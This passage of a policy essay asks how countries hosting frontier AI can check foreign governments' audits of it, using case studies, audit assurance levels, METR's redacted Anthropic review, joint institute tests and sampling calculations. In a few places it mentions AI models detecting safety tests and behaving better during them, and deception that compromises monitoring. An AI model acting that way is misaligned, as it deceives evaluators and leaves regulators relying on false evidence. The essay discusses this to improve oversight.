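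An AI model could detect a safety test and act more safely during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A host country that accepted the home regulator's test results would then be relying on misleading evidence, as Europe's authorities did with Volkswagen, even if the regulator was honest.

### Ireland and the technology companies

Under the GDPR, the privacy regulator in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border investigations. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. These companies are American or Chinese in origin, but Ireland has some of a home country's incentives because they employ thousands of people there and a few foreign multinationals pay a large share of its corporation tax. The Irish government spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it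 €13 billion in back taxes, and lost in 2024.

The law gives other countries a way to object. The Irish regulator sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to raise reasoned objections. If it rejects the objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority. The Irish regulator must then adopt a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

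| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices, 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's legal basis for advertising, 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the board also overturned the main legal finding. The Irish regulator had accepted in its draft that Facebook could rely on its contract with users to process their data for personalised advertising, but the other regulators disagreed. In the transfers case, the Irish regulator had proposed stopping the transfers but thought a fine was unnecessary.

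The board could raise the fines, but only after long delays. The transfers case took ten years from Maximillian Schrems's complaint in 2013. Partners can act faster in an emergency. In July 2023 Norway temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegian residents' data for certain kinds of personalised advertising, and in October the board told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. A new EU regulation, which will apply from April 2027, will normally give regulators 15 months to reach a draft decision in cross-border cases.

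Lack of money explains some of the Irish regulator's early record. Its budget was less than €2 million in 2014 and more than €23 million in 2022. As it grew, it imposed most of the largest GDPR fines, and no other authority objected when it fined TikTok €530 million in 2025. Critics still doubt its independence, especially since the government appointed a former head of public policy at Facebook Ireland as a commissioner that year. Some of the disputes were also honest disagreements about a new law, so a host should be careful about treating every lenient decision as proof of favouritism.

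### Chinese companies on American stock exchanges

American investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts. Since 2002, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected those auditors, including foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Under its rules, it can rely partly on a foreign regulator's inspections, and more heavily if that regulator is independent and rigorous.

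China kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years, arguing that audit files could contain state secrets. A 2013 agreement let the board request documents for investigations but did not lead to regular inspections. More than 200 Chinese companies nevertheless sold shares in New York. In April 2020 one of them, the coffee chain Luckin, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales.

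Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020. It required the US securities regulator to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later reduced the period to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, so companies audited by those firms now faced a deadline.

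The PCAOB and Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview staff. China had wanted to control what left the country, and the agreement allowed inspectors to view some personal data without taking copies. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. These companies, which perhaps had the most sensitive files, avoided inspection by delisting.

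More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The PCAOB had not chosen the audits at random, and it noted that first inspections elsewhere had produced similar results. Even so, investors had relied on this work for years while American inspectors were unable to check it.

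The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American capital and the law set a deadline after which they would lose access to it. Few countries that host frontier AI have comparable leverage over the United States or China.

### Capture, lack of capacity and deliberate protection

A government's audit of its own leading company can be untrustworthy for several reasons. The regulator may lack the people, access or legal power to find the problem. It may be captured, meaning that it has come to share the company's view of what is reasonable, often because its staff move between the two or depend on the company's goodwill. Or the government may want to shield the company, in which case even a capable and independent-minded inspector may not be free to report any problems.

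The four cases contain different mixtures.

| Case | Lack of capacity | Capture | Deliberate protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Little evidence |
| Volkswagen | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Some evidence |
| Ireland | Strong evidence in the early years | Disputed | Disputed |
| Chinese auditors | Unclear | Unclear | Strong evidence |

The FAA's 47 people could hardly supervise 1,500 at Boeing. But the House committee also found a problem that more engineers would not have solved. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for another aircraft, the 787. There is less evidence that the White House protected the MAX. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump on 12 March 2019 to defend the aircraft, but Trump announced its grounding the next day.

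China's refusal was government policy, written into law. It may have had more to do with secrecy than with hiding fraud, and China has punished auditors itself. In 2024 it fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan (about $62 million) over its audits of the property company Evergrande and suspended it for six months. But the motive made little difference to foreign investors as long as nobody outside China could check the audits.

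A host needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. It can lend evaluators to a regulator that is short of staff. It can ask a captured regulator to rotate inspectors, limit later employment with developers and let outsiders join its audits. If the government is deliberately protecting the company, better procedures won't help much, and the host needs evidence that the home government doesn't control. (The Volkswagen case shows that such evidence can come from a few researchers with the right equipment.)

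A host country has biases too. In the Volkswagen and Boeing cases, American and European authorities were each tougher on the foreign company than on their own. Each may have been right about the foreign company, but a host country with its own developer to promote could also exaggerate the faults of a foreign model.

### How closely is the US government tied to its developers?

The US government treats AI leadership as a national interest. An executive order of January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The following month, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* describes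 the plan as putting American supremacy ahead of risks. That is a campaign group's view, and the plan also gives CAISI the task of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

CAISI's instructions are more troubling for a host. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it asked CAISI to test models for dangerous capabilities and to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same agency would therefore supply the evidence a foreign regulator relied on and argue against that regulator's rules. The FAA once had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it, until Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996 after a fatal crash.

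The government is also a customer of the companies it would audit. In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small for the companies, but once the armed forces depend on a model, a regulator who wants to delay the next version has to deal with objections from the military as well as the company. In June 2025 the Army also made senior technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer, part-time lieutenant colonels.

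State ownership is weaker evidence in the American case. By the end of 2025 the US government had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, but had no such stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

The US government doesn't always protect its developers, either. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The export controls on Fable followed in June. These episodes make it hard to believe that Anthropic has simply captured the government. They also mean that a host can't take a negative American finding at face value, since a government in a dispute with a developer could have political reasons to call its model unsafe.

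Lack of capacity is the clearest weakness in American oversight. CAISI's tests are voluntary, whereas the FAA at least had the legal power to refuse to certify the MAX. Capture is plausible because the same small group of specialists can work for developers or test their models, but no documents like Boeing's are public to prove it. The US government already has an official policy of protecting its companies from foreign regulation. It is less certain that officials would hide a severe risk that also threatened Americans.

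A host country can therefore put some trust in American findings about biological weapons, stolen weights or loss of control, where the two countries' interests overlap. It should put much less trust in the absence of American warnings when the harm would fall mainly abroad. Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet there was reportedly a request to keep unreleased models from its AISI.

Another advantage of the United States as a home country is that other American institutions can expose a regulator's failures. The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages on the Boeing 737 MAX, whistleblowers came forward, and the inspector general publicly criticised the FAA. Much of this would probably happen after an AI disaster too, which is too late for a host country that wants to prevent one.

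### How closely is China tied to its developers?

Chinese developers have more direct financial links to the state. In January 2025 state-backed investors created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). That March, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou and Zhuhai announced investments totalling more than 1.5 billion yuan in Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. A state-backed investor also owns 1% of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and can appoint one of its directors. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew out of a private hedge fund.

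China's State Council set a target in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027. Officials who must meet a target like that also have a reason to keep models on the market.

The Chinese government can discipline its largest companies. It stopped the payments company Ant from listing its shares in 2020 and fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022. Both times it saw a threat to its own financial system, data or authority, so neither case shows that it would delay a Chinese AI model because of a danger to people in Brazil.

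Secrecy is the larger obstacle for a host government. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A foreign AI inspector who asked for training records or internal test results could be refused, as the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, was before 2022. The main concern is therefore that the government would deliberately protect its companies, even if Chinese evaluators are competent and honest.

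A host can test a Chinese developer's open-weight models itself, but it can't learn from those tests how well the developer guards its unreleased models. For that, it would have to rely on the Chinese government's word.

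## How could one country check another's AI audits?

A host country can check a foreign audit without repeating all of it. It can study the auditor's methods, sit in on tests, redo some of them or station its own inspectors at the developer. The more a check can reveal, the more it needs the consent of the developer and the home government, which the host may distrust. No check can make a shallow audit thorough, so the host should first ask what the auditor was able to examine.

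### What can an audit attest?

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades AI Assurance Levels. The auditor takes much of what the developer says on trust at the lowest level, and almost nothing at the highest. At the lowest level, the auditor tests a model mostly from outside, through an API (the connection that customers' software uses).

| Level | Time | Access the auditor needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
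|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access with safety filters on or off, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled testers, undisclosed models |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, computing records, staff interviews | Cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Long-running concealment, secret training runs |
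| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small secret training runs | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

The conclusions an auditor can honestly write differ just as much. After three weeks of API testing, it might say it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, it could say it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. It could say it had seen every large training run only at the third level. A host worried about a secret model would therefore get little reassurance from a certificate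 at the first two levels, even if the auditor was honest.

Brundage and colleagues also estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the top two. A frontier developer can easily afford this, but a small country's AI institute probably can't afford to repeat a second-level audit for every release, so it has to choose carefully what to check. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

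An accurate audit of one model can also give a wrong picture of the company. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public version of Fable is well protected while a thief copies the weights from a badly guarded research server. A host should therefore ask for a list of what the auditor did not examine.

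### Secrets, settings and updates

Developers and governments both have reasons to keep audit evidence from foreigners. Some findings are classified, and export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive.

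Each additional checker gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used a substantial amount of its credit for running public models. In May, it saw attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a developer could still reasonably ask how well five foreign governments would protect its files.

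Companies in other industries have ways to share secrets with outsiders. In a merger, for example, a small "clean team" may read the other company's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, with auditors working on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. This helps with trade secrets but less with classified findings, because the home government has to clear each foreign reader.

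Two honest auditors can get different results from the same model because they test it differently. Capability elicitation means drawing out what a model can do, for instance by improving the prompt. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the international network of government AI institutes, warns that without good elicitation, testers may badly misjudge a model's abilities. If an American auditor gave Fable ten attempts at a hacking task and a Japanese auditor gave it one, they could disagree about how dangerous it was even if neither had made a mistake.

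Changes to the software around a model, such as a loosened filter or a new tool, can also make an audit out of date. An auditor can record a statistical signature of the model's responses and later check whether the version on sale matches it. The signature may not reveal a loosened filter, so the host also needs a record of the settings around the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, so two auditors can agree and both be wrong.

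### What METR saw and Parliament did not

METR's study of Anthropic is the best recent example of how much a foreign reader may have to take on trust. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

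METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives these conclusions, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

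The conclusion is stronger than the published evidence supports. The evidence centres on an index of many test scores, which METR used to estimate that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. With other reasonable choices of method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. A regulator in London who reanalysed only the public figures could sensibly settle on 1.4 and think METR had exaggerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the pace will increase further.

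The same problem affected the company's own risk report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was also just below two, but the company added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

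The difference matters because a factor of two was an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A host with only the public version would have had little reason to question Anthropic's judgment.

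METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A host country should insist on at least this much disclosure in any foreign audit it accepts.

Other reviews had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. When a developer has a veto, a foreign reader who sees only favourable reviews can't tell whether the developer blocked unfavourable ones.

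The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for the full METR report on 27 November, and the company refused on 4 December. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that can read it in private.

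Byrne's argument is good, and it would be even stronger coming from a regulator with secure facilities and technical staff. But British regulators lack the European Commission's power to demand such documents.

### Common protocols

The least intrusive check is to agree in advance how to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the American, British, Japanese and EU institutes, has written its first best-practice guide. The guide tells evaluators to first define what they are measuring, to use the same scoring rules for every model, and to record each change to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the result. A foreign institute could use this record to see whether the auditor had stopped trying changes too early.

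The guide recognises that giving every model an identical test isn't always fair. Scoring should always be the same, but a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators may need to adapt the prompt to that model. So two institutes that both follow the guide may still use different prompts and get different scores.

Its main weakness is its narrow scope. It covers automated tests, in which software grades the answers, and mostly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents, how a model tends to behave and how much it helps a person cause harm. It also gives no advice on interpreting the results. A host would find no agreed method there for testing whether Fable's classifier stops hackers or whether the model helps an amateur make a weapon.

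UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network, which met in Seoul in July, will focus particularly on agents next. The institute is also due to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

The institutes still have to decide what to send each other. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would hold back test questions on biological or cyber weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. Publishing them could help criminals, and developers could train their models on the questions. Keeping this material from the public is sensible, but another government can't fully check a weapons test without seeing the questions. Institutes therefore need a confidential channel for sharing such material as well as a public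 standard.

### What have the joint tests found?

Several institutes can test the same model to see whether they get the same result. The network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three such exercises. In the first, in November 2024, it tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, answering faithfully from a given text, and several languages. It ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how well the institutes' tools worked together. Members compared their documentation and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. They published lessons about the testing process, not the model.

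Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. The institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages and whether an AI system can grade the answers as reliably as a person. They gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI graders' reliability also varied.

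An American auditor who tests a model only in English could miss a weakness that Kenyan users would find when using Kiswahili. Kenya could repeat the safeguard tests in Kiswahili at little cost and accept the rest of the audit.

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity as the problem areas. The institutes ran tasks from existing public tests on several models, mainly to study how to run such tests well. They were not trying to rank the models. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use tools, so a small difference in the set-up can change every later step.

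The exercises have improved testing methods, but they provide little evidence about whether one country can trust another's verdict. None was designed to measure how often two institutes, working separately, would agree that a frontier model was safe enough to release. The United States, the country that matters most, belongs to the network but is missing from the participant lists for the second and third exercises. NAAIMES's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea for the second, and UK AISI names the same nine for the third.

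An exercise would reveal more if the correct answer were known in advance. A developer could secretly train a dangerous ability into a copy of a model and give it to several institutes, along with some harmless copies. The institutes would work separately for the same number of days. The host would then learn how often each institute detects the dangerous ability and how often it raises a false alarm. Hosts currently have no such error rates, so the results would be useful even though an institute that finds planted hazards could still miss natural ones.

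### Watching an audit

An observer can see things that a written report leaves out. If a British evaluator joined CAISI's team for its test of the next Fable, she could check that the testers had the right version, that Anthropic's staff did not steer them away from awkward questions, and that nobody quietly left out a bad result. She could then compare the final report with what she had seen. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement already observe each other's certification bodies.

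A British observer would need access to the same sensitive material as the American testers, so classified tests might be closed to her. People also work more carefully when someone is watching. Britain could reduce this problem by choosing which audits to observe and telling the American team only shortly before each one begins.

Britain's Cabinet Office announced that Britain and Canada would regularly exchange information on the abilities and risks of frontier AI and on testing methods, and that they were exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They also plan to share sensitive reports through suitable channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Those channels could carry the test questions and weapons findings that institutes can't publish.

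The partnership is a good place to practise, even though "exploring" is a cautious word and neither government is the home regulator of Anthropic or OpenAI. The two institutes could work out how to share secret results and settle disagreements before either asks Washington for the same access.

### Repeating part of an audit

Re-performance means repeating part of an audit to see whether it gives the same result. It gives the host country its own evidence, whereas an observer mostly learns how carefully the auditors worked. However, repeating only a few checks proves very little.

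Suppose a home auditor has passed a large number of models, and 10% of those passes are wrong. The host repeats the audits for a random sample of the passes. If the host always recognises a wrong pass, each repeated audit has a 90% chance of finding no error. The chance that 22 audits all find no error is 0.9²², or about 10%, so the host has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. With five audits, that chance is only 41%.

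| Share of passes that are wrong | Chance that five checks find an error | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 230 |
| 5% | 23% | 45 |
| 10% | 41% | 22 |
| 20% | 67% | 11 |
| 50% | 97% | 4 |

Five checks are enough to expose a very poor auditor but not a mediocre one. Even if an auditor were wrong 45% of the time, five checks would find no errors about once in 20 attempts. Checks can also miss errors. If the host overlooked one wrong pass in five, it would need 28 checks instead of 22 to have the same chance of finding an error.

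Frontier releases are too few for this kind of sampling. If a home auditor passed 20 models in a year and two of the passes were wrong, the host would have to repeat 14 of the 20 audits for a 90% chance of catching at least one of them. At $1 million or more for each second-level audit, that would cost at least $14 million and save the host little work.

A host can get more from its effort by sampling individual tests instead of whole audits. A single audit of Fable may contain hundreds of results. Repeating 22 of them is manageable and would be a good way to catch invented or carelessly recorded results. But the tests in one audit are not independent. If the auditor used a poor method throughout, the host could repeat all 22 tests with that method and get the same wrong answers.

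The host country should repeat some tests exactly as the auditor ran them and redo others in its own way. If an exact repeat gives a different result, the auditor may have made a mistake or reported the result dishonestly, though models also vary a little from run to run. If the host's own methods give a more dangerous result, the auditor may have been honest but not skilled or persistent enough. The host might drop a dishonest auditor and train a weak one.

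The host country should also pick some tests at random and others because a mistake would be especially harmful. The random tests let it estimate how often the auditor is wrong, and the auditor can't prepare for them. The others could cover harms that the home regulator has little reason to look for, such as attacks on the host's hospitals.

None of this is possible unless the auditor keeps its prompts, settings and logs, and the developer keeps the version that was audited. Versions of Fable change so quickly that a host country could find the audited version gone if it starts checking late. The host could recognize an audit only if it gets access to the audited version for, say, a year.

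Secrecy is also a problem, because the host may not want to show the developer its test questions, and the developer won't want to hand over the model. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip, could let the host run its test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

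### Foreign inspectors inside the laboratory

A visiting inspector sees only a few weeks of a developer's work, while a resident inspector could watch decisions as the company makes them and examine models it uses only internally. Hungary has reportedly proposed placing EU teams in AI laboratories. Most of the important laboratories are in the United States, so the companies would have to invite the teams, and the US government would at least have to tolerate them.

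The closest existing arrangement is between two American organisations. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

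A foreign government could try to place one of its own evaluators on a team like this. Anthropic would probably be more wary of her than of METR, because she would answer to another state and might bring back knowledge that helps that state's companies. Anthropic could let her read sensitive files on site without copying them, much as American audit inspectors are allowed to view some personal data in China. Her government would then have to rely on her memory and judgment, but it would still have far more to go on than the British committee has now.

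A British inspector's right to report matters as much as her access. Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings from what it publishes. If the company or the US government could also edit what the inspector sent to London, her presence might do harm, because British ministers would think they had a full account. At a minimum, she should be able to tell her own government, without anyone's approval, whether she agrees with the official audit and whether anyone has refused to give her evidence.

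Resident inspectors can also grow too close to the company. A foreign inspector would share an office with the developer's staff for months, though unlike the Boeing employees who represented the FAA, she would not depend on the company for her salary and career. Her government should rotate its inspectors regularly and ask a colleague at home to review her conclusions.

### Tracking the computing power

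All of these checks start from models that the developer has disclosed. To find a secret one, an inspector has to check how the developer used its computing power, because training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips for weeks or months. If the developer's records account for the use of all its chips, a large hidden project is unlikely.

Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting (checking how a company used its computing power) technically difficult. At the second assurance level, the auditor sees records of how the company divided its computing power but largely has to trust them. At the third, cryptographic methods would make the records hard to forge and could show that a particular model came from the training run the company described. At the fourth, the chips would report what they were running, and inspectors would visit data centres unannounced and take some chips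 apart to look for tampering.

This is the most intrusive check because it covers everything the company does with its chips, including work unrelated to safety. Brundage and colleagues compare the fourth level to arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Two rivals might accept such inspections if each could inspect the other. A host with no frontier developer has nothing comparable to offer, so it would probably have to rely on an inspection that others had negotiated.

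Compute accounting also could not show whether Fable is safe, which is the host's main question, though it could show that Anthropic had trained no secret model. It works best for large training runs. A developer can make an existing model more dangerous with much less computing power, for example by training away its refusals, and an inspector could easily overlook a job that small.

### When Washington closed the door

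In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI before release, which showed that the US government could stop its closest ally from checking American models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story of 25 September, reports that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared them with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, gives another reason, that the United States should go first "because they're American companies".

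The first reason has some merit. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help a government repair its own systems, and every additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But giving CAISI a short head start would have met that concern without keeping the models from Britain until release.

Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the companies raised no objection and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. The order of events is not quite clear. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the news of 25 September as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The company may have begun to hold models back before the request became public,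 for its own reasons or because officials had already spoken to it.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give Britain early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report, according to The Straits Times. *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a parliamentary question and answer of 3 December, gives the British government's position that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". The answer doesn't include the models' names or specify whether AISI now sees every model that CAISI sees.

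The two news reports were only about two weeks apart, but frontier models change so quickly that an entire release can happen in that time. Britain also had no legal remedy, and a developer that must choose between a British request and an American one will probably follow the American one. Observation, re-performance and resident inspectors would all be vulnerable to the same kind of request, but tests of open-weight models would not.

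A host country can't stop a home government from blocking an agreed check, but it can decide in advance how to respond. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about whatever it could not see, as financial auditors sometimes do. A host could apply the same rule to a home government. If Washington blocked a check that both sides had agreed on, Britain would stop counting American audits of that model until Washington restored access. Britain could still allow the model on sale but keep it out of hospitals and power stations while it ran its own tests through the public API.

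## Should an international body vouch for national regulators?

If twenty hosts each asked Washington for the same access and records, they would duplicate a lot of work, and Washington could easily refuse any one of them. An international organisation could instead examine each national regulator once and share its findings with every host. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of this called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, not companies or models, and participating states would restrict trade in AI with any state that lacked a certificate.

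### From standards to trade bans

The IAIO would first agree minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues sketch a set based on licences. A developer would need a licence for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe the data, training and hardware to its regulator in advance. The developer itself would also need a licence, which would depend on its security and past conduct. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need one too, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's and a hundredth of California's, so the scheme would cover many more models than either law does.

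The IAIO would then audit each state to check whether it had written the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. The home regulator would still deal with the developers. A state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself.

This division of labour is partly meant to protect secrets. If international staff inspected the leading laboratories, some inspectors might take training methods back to their own countries. National regulators would therefore keep the technical details, and the IAIO would mainly see how well the regulators worked. That makes the scheme easier for a country like the United States to accept, but it also denies hosts the evidence they most want. An IAIO assessor could confirm that CAISI has a sound procedure for testing Fable's cyber abilities without seeing any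 results.

Participating states would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import or sell AI products if any part of the supply chain came from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could also refuse to export advanced chips there. Trager and colleagues suggest eventually making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments are usually reluctant to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave it to another. Under this rule, a government that spared a trading partner would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that such a strict agreement would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

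Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar agency but relies on controlling chips, which states without a certified regime could not import. Chips are easier to control than software that customers use over the internet. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers.

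Other proposals would have international bodies judge the models themselves. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if audits showed an unacceptable risk. They quote the British institute's warning that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe. The IAIO would avoid part of this problem because it would never declare a model safe. But a regulator could meet every rule on laws, staff and independence yet still use tests that miss a dangerous ability.

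### How many decisions would it save?

If each of 20 countries judges the other 19, they make 20 × 19 = 380 one-way decisions, while a central body would make 20. But this comparison overstates the central body's advantage, because most countries have no frontier developer and nobody needs to assess their oversight yet. If three of the 20 are home to the leading developers, countries need to make only 3 × 19 = 57 decisions about each other.

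| Arrangement | Assessments | Reviews a year, if each assessment lasts two years |
|---|---|---|
| Every country judges every other | 380 | 190 |
| Every country judges the three main home countries | 57 | about 28 |
| One body assesses all 20 countries | 20 | 10 |
| One body assesses the three main home countries | 3 | one or two |

Even 57 assessments are a lot for the few people who can assess a frontier AI regulator. A central body could put its best assessors on each case and give them months to work on it. It could also request access on behalf of every host, and a home government would find that harder to refuse than a request from a single host.

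As with a shared audit, though, a single wrong assessment would mislead every host. A single certificate also would not reflect differences between hosts. One host may worry mostly about attacks on its hospitals and another about safeguards in its own languages, and they may tolerate different levels of risk. It would be better for the body to publish a detailed assessment and let each host decide what to accept. Hosts would still have to make 57 decisions, but most would be short.

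### Aviation: who audits and who punishes

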